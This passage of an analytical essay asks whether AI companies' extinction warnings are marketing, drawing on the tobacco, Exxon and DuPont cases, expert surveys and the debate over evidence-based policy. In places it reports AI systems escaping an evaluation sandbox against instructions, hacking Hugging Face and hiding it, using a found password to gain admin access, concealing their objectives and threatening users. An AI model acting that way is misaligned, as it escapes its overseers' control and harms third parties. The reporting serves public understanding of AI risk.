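Seymour does not doubt that the staff who give these warnings believe them, but thinks the belief that AI might destroy humanity is convenient, because it gives conscientious people a reason to build AI before careless ones do and society a reason to fund them. Seymour also thinks the fear rests on a confusion, in which researchers speak of a model's "goals" because this helps them predict its behaviour, and then treat those goals as real causes that could give rise to new ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This second argument is about whether the warnings are true, so even if it is right, it does not help to show whether companies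 profit from them.

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry exploited old stories about intelligent machines and the public's awe of clever technologists so well that its leaders now seem to believe the myth themselves. This would explain why people who profit from a story are also frightened by it. But this explanation is very hard to test, because an executive who had absorbed a useful myth would behave just like one who had examined the evidence and become worried.

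Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported that Amodei had repeated a warning of a "serious employment crisis" right after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that the company gave only a few partners access. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and added that the doomerism hadn't helped. He is not a disinterested critic, since he competes with Anthropic for customers and signed the 2023 extinction statement himself. His accusation is also odd, because it amounts to saying that Anthropic markets itself with fear and that the fear does the industry no good.

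### Why the largest companies don't join in

The companies did not invent the idea that AI could cause extinction. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the charge of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns predate OpenAI and Anthropic by decades (transcript on openparliament.ca). He allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product, but thinks they are mainly frightened of what they are about to build and want somebody to step in and defuse the race. The age of the concerns can't explain why a particular executive repeats them, though, since sellers often borrow other people's ideas.

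A stronger reply is that most leaders of the largest technology companies have dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. If warnings of extinction raised the value of AI companies, these companies would have good reason to give them, because they have put enormous sums into AI and employ people who know how to please investors. Nvidia's market value grew about eightfold in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, under a chief executive who compared AI to a microwave oven. This suggests that the warnings don't raise a company's value, unless the industry's most successful executives have overlooked the benefit.

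The success of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia is good evidence that a company can attract investors without frightening anybody. It is weaker evidence that fear has never helped a company that used it, because companies differ in how much they can gain from warnings and how much they can lose to regulation. Meta and Amazon were already rich and didn't need to convince investors of their importance, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic began with no products and needed billions of dollars. A large company also has more existing business that regulation could disrupt. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that give the warnings, so it can benefit from the excitement they create without giving warnings itself.

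Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China train general-purpose models, as Anthropic does, but neither has regularly warned that such models could end humanity. A new company evidently doesn't have to give such warnings to get started. Neither has raised as much money as Anthropic, but they differ from it in so many ways that nobody could say how much of the gap is due to what they say about danger.

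Another approach is to follow one company over time. Altman spoke more mildly about extinction as OpenAI approached profitability. The payoff condition predicts this, because a famous company gains less from looking capable and has more to lose from regulation. But Altman may also have become less worried. Amodei's case fits the advertising argument less well, because he published his long essay on the benefits of AI in October 2024, while Anthropic was raising a great deal of money. Someone using fear to raise funds would have published that essay at another time.

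In that essay Amodei explained why he usually talked about risks. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI leaders write about the future, quotes four reasons: he wanted to "maximize leverage" and to avoid looking like a propagandist, being grandiose, or taking on the baggage of science fiction. On propaganda, he observed that AI companies that praise their own technology can seem to be distracting people from its downsides.

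This is the public's most direct evidence about motive, and both sides can use it. Amodei had thought about how each message would make Anthropic look and had concluded that talk of benefits sounds self-serving, which implies that talk of risks sounds more trustworthy. A sincere person who wanted to be believed might reason this way, and so might a good publicist. To tell which motive was at work, we would need internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco companies, such as a memo showing that staff chose a warning because they expected it to raise money.

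### What Anthropic told investors

Investors had heard Anthropic's warnings for years before the company set out to sell shares to the public. Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO* describes a reported funding round of $65 billion that valued the company at about $965 billion. The warnings had not driven investors away, but they may not have attracted them either, since investors could also consider Anthropic's revenue and how its models compared with its rivals'.

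Anthropic's legal structure may cost it money. It is a public benefit corporation, which means that it must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the shares. Any such discount would result from the legal commitment, however, and public warnings alone might cost the company nothing.

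On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential investors. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk section contains 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. Length by itself means little, since Mills' figures also include 50,400 words from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody accuses of endangering humanity.

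The content of Anthropic's risk factors is more unusual. The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended might decline. It also said the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

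None of this is much like advertising, but warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence that a company will be candid when candour could hurt it. American investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. The State of AI, a news site, argued in September that talking about extinction had for years set Anthropic apart from competitors at little risk to the company, and that a document signed by its officers and directors would raise the stakes. The stakes are higher for false statements, but they may be lower for frightening ones, because investors who were told that the product could destroy humanity would have little ground to complain later that the company hid the risk.

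Some of the disclosures are riskier for Anthropic than others. The warning about extinction describes a harm that hasn't happened, so nobody can sue over it yet. But Anthropic also disclosed, as Mills reported, that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These incidents have identifiable victims who could sue, so admitting to them is better evidence of openness than the warning about extinction.

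The founders' letter to prospective shareholders comes closest to what Serazio describes. Ortutay quotes them as saying that building AI means harnessing cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The founders mention the danger and the power in the same sentence, to people they want to buy shares, and go on to present the sale as a step toward reducing the danger.

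Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly a complaint about the law, which requires a company to tell investors what might happen to their money. But Ortutay's quotations support the objection. When Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, it listed the consequences as safety incidents, intervention by regulators, and harm to its reputation and business.

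Economists could test whether warnings raise a company's value by comparing the change in its share price just after each warning with the change at similar companies. They would have to exclude warnings that coincide with a product launch, as Amodei's warning about jobs did. Most of the companies that warn about extinction had no daily share prices to study while they remained private.

### Hostility, legislation and a lawsuit

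The harm to the companies is easier to see than the benefit. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about the use of AI, according to a Pew survey cited in Axios' article on consumers. Only 22% of Generation Z told Gallup that they were excited about it. Opponents and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects in 2025, worth more than $150 billion, according to a CNBC count that Axios also cited. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion data centre. If the warnings are marketing, at least one specialist has a low opinion of how the companies do it. Paul Argenti, an expert on corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, told Axios that technology people had never been great communicators, and that Google and Microsoft had savvier strategies than the frontier AI companies.

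But people can dislike AI without having listened to Amodei, because they worry about electricity bills, their jobs or their children's homework. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. People avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about employment, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues checked this pattern by testing messages on 1,063 people.

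If they are right, a company loses less public goodwill by warning about extinction than by warning about jobs. An executive who wanted to look powerful without annoying anyone would therefore do better to talk about extinction. It would also mean that Amodei, who has talked a good deal about unemployment as well as warning about extinction, did not limit himself to the subject that loses less goodwill.

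The reaction to the warnings by Anthropic staff in September 2026 suggests that warning of extinction can damage a company's reputation. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport wrote that representatives of an American company were claiming to build what they believed was a weapon of mass destruction, and had no interest in stopping. Newport had spent years arguing against AI hype, and if such warnings were just advertising, we would expect a critic of hype to dismiss them. Current Affairs ran an article titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. These are only two commentators, but neither seems to think better of the company because of the warnings.

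Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar responded to the warnings by announcing plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had a strict safety regime (Phillips, 2026, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). The bill may have little chance of passing, but it would ban the product that these companies tell investors they are working towards. A small increase in the probability of such a large loss can outweigh the gain in reputation from warning of danger.

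Phillips, who like Seymour writes from the left, does not think the alarm depends on trusting what executives say. The Sanders proposal came shortly after revelations that a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of the closed environment where the company was evaluating them. They reached the open internet against explicit instructions, hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Such an event makes a warning more believable, and also more damaging to the company whose agents were responsible.

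Plaintiffs have also used the warnings against the companies in court. Claims Journal reported that nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. Defending the suit will cost these companies very little by their standards, but they could lose their main business if the court rules against them.

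The suit also illustrates a legal risk of giving warnings that tobacco executives understood well. A company that has publicly described a danger cannot later claim ignorance of it. In an ordinary product case, a warning may help the defendant because the customer knew the risk and accepted it. That defence makes little sense when everyone is at risk and most people never bought the product. Avoiding warnings doesn't fully protect a company either, since Meta is among the defendants even though Zuckerberg has played down the danger.

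### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The complaint about distraction is that the public and politicians neglect other problems while they think about extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people told to choose between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and the use of AI in war, while technology executives get extremely rich.

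*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the warnings directly with the tobacco companies' response to evidence of present harm, which was to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making, argues that AI companies respond to such evidence by pointing to a bigger harm in the future. This makes present problems look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control what they have made.

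Kayser-Bril cites a sequence of events in Europe as evidence. Before 2023, policymakers who spoke of AI risks meant proven ones such as discrimination. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

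The order of events is suggestive, but other things changed at the same time, most importantly the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. European governments also had ordinary economic reasons for wanting a weaker law. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still covers present-day issues such as software that sorts job applicants, so talk of extinction did not stop lawmakers from addressing them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

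One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how much it would matter.

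As expected, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, whereas they should have fallen if the warnings distracted people from those harms. The 0.12-point rise in the third experiment was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

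In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment repeated the measurement with more people and found a small rise that could easily have been due to chance. Throughout the experiments, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

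So the simplest version of the complaint, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias, is probably wrong. The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since each participant read five headlines and answered straight away. People using a rating scale can also raise one worry without lowering another, whereas a parliament that gives more time to one issue has less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril defends this institutional version of the complaint.

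Companies that dismiss the risk of extinction have also used the distraction argument. Around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, urged people to concentrate on current issues. His advice is hard to explain if the industry benefits from turning attention away from present harms. A company may prefer whichever subject is less likely to lead to a law that affects it. Rules about catastrophic risk were a serious threat to Meta, which let anyone download its models for free.

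### Arms makers, reactors and the hyperloop

If danger can sell a product, arms makers may be a better comparison than tobacco companies. They have a long history of threat inflation, or exaggerating a danger to win support or orders. H. H. Mulliner was the managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made naval guns. From 1906 he told the British government that Germany was expanding its capacity to make such guns. His information helped set off the naval scare of 1909, when crowds demanded eight new battleships. The government had planned four but eventually ordered eight. By 1912 Germany had finished far fewer battleships than the alarmists had predicted.

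In the late 1950s American politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and missile contractors stood to gain. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

In these cases the sellers gained a lot from fear and risked almost nothing, because the dangerous weapons belonged to somebody else. Fear of German guns led nobody to propose a ban on British ones. An AI company that warns of extinction is warning about its own product, as a cigarette maker would have been if it had warned about smoking, which invites people to restrict it.

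AI companies sometimes make the arms maker's argument. In the reasoning Seymour describes, responsible people must build dangerous AI before irresponsible people do. Companies that argue this way present a rival as the threat and offer their own product as protection. Threat inflation is a better comparison than tobacco for this argument, and an analyst should be suspicious of the argument for the same reason people became suspicious of Mulliner. But threat inflation is a poor comparison when someone at an AI company says that nobody, including their own company, knows how to build such a system safely.

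Kayser-Bril points out that the nuclear energy industry always played down the danger of its reactors. The payoff condition explains the difference from AI. A household that buys electricity gains nothing from a reactor's capacity to explode, but an AI customer may want the same general ability that makes a model dangerous. In this respect, nuclear power is more like tobacco than like AI.

Kayser-Bril cites a precedent from 2013, when Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory. Kayser-Bril says Musk did this to derail plans for high-speed rail in California. But the hyperloop was a promise, not a danger, and it wasn't a very successful distraction, since California began building the railway in 2015.

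The American government disproved the missile gap with photographs it obtained independently of the companies selling missiles. Outside testers with full access to a company's models could similarly check claims about what those models can do now. But they could not test systems that nobody has built yet, and most warnings about extinction are about such systems.

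## Does it matter that the catastrophe is forecast?

When the tobacco companies began to dispute the danger of smoking, doctors already had patients with lung cancer to study. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so doubts about it may be honest.

Industries have also manufactured doubt about forecasts, as oil companies did over global warming. For more than a decade, CFC makers disputed a prediction that their products would damage the ozone layer, though in their case it is harder to say how much of the doubt was honest.

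### Exxon's climate projections

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares what the oil company's scientists predicted with what then happened. It uses 12 documents from 1977 to 2003, of which seven were internal memos and five were journal papers. It first compares the projections with measured temperatures over time, then repeats the comparison using the amount of carbon dioxide that actually entered the air, so that a projection would not fail merely because Exxon had misjudged how much fuel people would burn.

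Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. They averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, much the same as academic and government projections of the period. Supran and colleagues also gave projections a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming the temperature would never change. The projections that Exxon's own scientists modelled averaged 72%, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

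Exxon's executives told the public something different. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* describes advertisements in major publications that suggested scientists were divided and understood the climate poorly. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran lists other contradictions between the company's data and its statements. For example, Exxon pretended not to know when human-caused warming would become measurable, though its scientists had expected that to happen in about 2000.

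The accuracy figures don't prove bad faith, because in 1982 nobody could know which projections would turn out right, and a company that hid an inaccurate projection it believed would have been just as deceptive. The case against Exxon is that its scientists' best estimate agreed with that of outside scientists while its executives called the subject too unsettled to act on. ExxonMobil replied that its understanding had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community". That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the charge. Although Exxon had published some of the science, it kept from the public the fact that its own experts accepted it.

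A company can manufacture doubt about a harm that has not happened yet. To prove it, an investigator needs evidence that the company's private estimate of the danger was higher than its public one. At the frontier AI companies, some public estimates are already high. According to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an Anthropic employee put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and an OpenAI employee reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A gap like Exxon's between private and public estimates is easier to imagine at a company whose leaders dismiss the danger, though none has become public.

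### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. At that time nobody had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs or any resulting increase in cancer.

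DuPont, the largest producer, said the theory was unproven, and the producers jointly paid for research on the atmosphere. That December, DuPont told Congress it would stop making the chemicals if credible scientific data showed they threatened health, and it repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975. But it did not say how much ozone would have to disappear, who would judge the evidence, or whether a good prediction would be enough without a measurement.

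In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. It lowered the estimate to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Anyone following those reports had honest grounds for doubt, because the danger appeared to be shrinking. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. When federal regulators proposed further limits in 1980, producers and their customers formed a lobby to oppose them. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes at about the same time.

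In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions that take place on ice clouds in the polar cold. Scientists' uncertainty had been genuine, but the damage was much worse than their latest estimates. In September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the hole, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

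In early 1988 three senators asked DuPont to honour its promise. On 4 March its chairman refused, writing that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

DuPont kept its promise and gave up an established business within ten days of an authoritative measurement. But it had waited until the loss was measurable, although the chemicals stay in the air for decades, and it had let work on substitutes lapse in the meantime. By 1988 the treaty had also created a market for substitutes. An outsider in 1983 would have had great difficulty telling whether DuPont's doubts were honest, and someone judging an AI company today has the same problem.

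### How far AI researchers agree

Scientists could test the climate and ozone forecasts piece by piece. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and an observatory in Hawaii had measured its rise in the atmosphere since 1958. Chemists measured how fast the ozone reactions ran in the laboratory, and instruments on balloons detected the expected chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. The experts disagreed mainly about how much damage would follow and how soon. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

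AI researchers disagree about whether the mechanism exists. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes one proposed route to catastrophe. It says that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Critics such as Seymour doubt that a model has goals of its own. Scientists can calculate how much heat a given quantity of carbon dioxide traps, but no equation converts a model's test results into a probability of losing control of it.

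People often cite surveys instead of such a calculation. In the best known, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which drew on a standing panel that had 339 expert members in 2025, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

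| Who answered, and when | Response rate | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | About 14% of roughly 20,000 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answered this question) |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | 20% of the 826 people invited through channels the organisers tracked | For each of 24 risks, a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
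| Members of the expert panel, May and June 2026 | Not given | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, 10% if it progresses rapidly |

The three results can't be averaged because they describe different events. A cybercrime wave that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study even if nobody died. That is probably one reason the study's probabilities are so much higher than the panel's, which for 2030 were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

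In the 2023 survey the mean was three times the median, so a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Wording also has a large effect on such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the same survey produced median dates almost 70 years apart, depending on whether it asked about machines that outperform people at every task or about the full automation of labour. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk.

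Survey results also depend on who responds. When organisers put a similar question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5% before the event began. People who attend such an event are not typical, but people who answer a long questionnaire about the future of AI may not be either. More than four-fifths of the researchers invited in 2023 did not respond.

According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, without suggesting any particular danger. Most gave an answer other than extinction. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which they can see every day.

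These surveys are also ageing. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results of its 2024 survey as forthcoming. In November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models and used the 2023 researchers as its benchmark. The models' answers aren't independent evidence, since the models learned from human writing. The same month Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a view about policy, which someone could hold while thinking catastrophe quite unlikely.

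Uncertainty about AI is therefore much deeper than uncertainty about climate was in 1979, and no company had to manufacture it. This isn't reassuring, because a median of 5% is a very high probability for the end of humanity, and wide disagreement among experts doesn't show that the true figure is low. A company can honestly say that nobody knows how dangerous its future models will be, but it would be dishonest to present that as evidence that they will be safe.

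### What had happened by December 2026

Some parts of the forecast no longer depend on theory. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, and the institute had not planted any weaknesses in it. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

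The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. So the result is strong evidence that these models can do skilled and original hacking, but weaker evidence that they could defeat an organisation watching for them, and no evidence that they would attack without being told to.

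The escape of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is better evidence on that last point. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since run its frontier training without a live internet connection.

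The kind of catastrophe people forecast would require a model that could do enormous damage, acted against its developers' wishes, and couldn't be stopped in time. By December 2026 there was good evidence of dangerous ability in one field, hacking, and there were a few examples of models acting outside the limits their developers had set. People regained control in those cases. OpenAI could still switch off its own training, and nobody has reported a death from the incidents.

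Companies may catch each failure as they caught the earlier ones if later models are only somewhat better, but past recoveries are a poor guide if models improve much faster than the methods for containing them. Forecasters on the expert panel split in a similar way over whether smaller disasters would bring in protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Most of them expect a smaller disaster, with the median expert giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

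The 2026 incidents confirm parts of the mechanism but don't measure the harm. In that way they are more like the chlorine that the balloons found in the stratosphere than like the ozone hole.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent people from ever getting it. They think the evidence about AI is lopsided because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Evidence also tends to look good until the first disaster, as it did for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

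Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess who made three similar statements about waiting for better evidence. One came from a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a critic of climate policy in 1990, and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. The resemblance is close, but it proves less than it seems to, because someone who rightly resisted a false alarm would have used the same words, and Casper and colleagues took their historical examples from industries that turned out to be wrong.

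Their distinction between substantive and process regulation is more useful. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

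They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and Britain only one, its AI Security Institute. They also explain that companies might not volunteer the information because lawyers commonly advise firms against writing down the dangers of their products, in case a plaintiff later obtains the documents. If AI companies take that advice, a future court may find no equivalent of the internal memos that exposed Exxon and the cigarette makers.

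Hiscott (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Smokescreen* but concedes that the tobacco comparison is imperfect because some AI leaders do talk about the risks. Both works quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green had seen the method firsthand, but "always" is too strong, since patients benefit when regulators demand proof that a drug works.

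Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a serious case for the other side. They argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there is no past data to check them against. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain by looking up how often it rained on days with that forecast, but nobody can do this for extinction. If governments act on such estimates anyway, it is hard to say where they should stop, because even a tiny probability of extinction can seem to justify almost any restriction.

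Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to ask about marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a search engine would give a poisoner the same instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot protects nobody and takes a useful tool from everyone else. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, which justifies checking the argument carefully but not rejecting it.

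Early alarms about AI have sometimes been wrong as well. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, for fear that people would misuse it. The company released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A law written to contain GPT-2 would have addressed the wrong danger and might still be in force. Substantive rules are hard to reverse once companies have built their business around them, and the cost of complying can protect large firms from smaller competitors.

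These arguments are strong against bans and licences, but much weaker against a duty to report incidents. A reporting rule based on a mistaken fear creates some paperwork, and the reports would help to correct the mistake. Independent assessments are a greater burden, particularly for a small developer, but Casper and colleagues would confine most of these duties to frontier systems. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do several of these things voluntarily.

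The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, written in 2024 by 17 academics and technologists led by Rishi Bommasani, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy and supported model testing and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues reply that the article gave regulators no definite part in any of this. They also found that five of the 17, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The article later acknowledged that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

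### Asking for a standard in advance

Since honest and dishonest people both ask for more evidence, a useful test is whether they commit themselves to anything when they ask:

> Does the speaker say in advance what evidence would be enough to act on, and help to produce it?

A company's promise to stop if its product proves harmful isn't enough by itself. In March 1954 George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said that if the company had any thought or knowledge that its product harmed consumers, "we would stop business tomorrow". Weissman did not say what would count as knowledge, and the company sold cigarettes for decades after the Surgeon General's report. A proper standard specifies something people could observe, who will judge it and what will follow, and it can be met before the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. Helping to produce the evidence means funding research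 on questions that are awkward for the company, giving outsiders access, and publishing unfavourable results.

| Speaker | Standard stated in advance | Help in producing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies from 1954 | None that anyone could apply | Paid for research, but mostly on other questions |
| Exxon, 1977 to 2003 | None in the public statements described above | Modelled the climate well and published some of it, while executives cast doubt on the science |
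| DuPont, 1974 to 1988 | Promised to stop production, but did not define the evidence | Helped to pay for atmospheric research, but dropped its work on substitutes |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2024 | Four milestones for research and policy, with no way to tell when anyone has reached them | Called for testing, a registry and incident reports |

The milestones in the last row include a taxonomy of risks and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues call them "unworkably vague" and point out that existing reports arguably meet some already. The criticism is fair, but honest academics are also often vague when they have to agree on a text with 16 other people. The test can identify a speaker who has made no commitment, but not the reason.

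Frontier AI companies do better on the first half of the test than any industry in the table. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published policies that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when a model reaches them. The main weakness is that each company sets the thresholds in its own policy, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can revise the policy when it becomes inconvenient. How well the companies do on the second half depends largely on who controls the publication of their test results.

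It is fair to ask the same question of people who forecast catastrophe. Someone who says the risk is 50% should be able to name a result that would lower that figure, such as several generations of more capable models staying within their limits even when they have a chance to escape. If nothing would change their mind, their forecast is no easier to test than Weissman's promise.

Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress objected in 2024 that the California bill had too little empirical evidence behind it, which was reasonable at the time. They could now say whether a model breaking into a hardened network unaided for $168 is the kind of evidence they meant and, if not, what kind would be.

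## Who controls the safety research done inside the companies?

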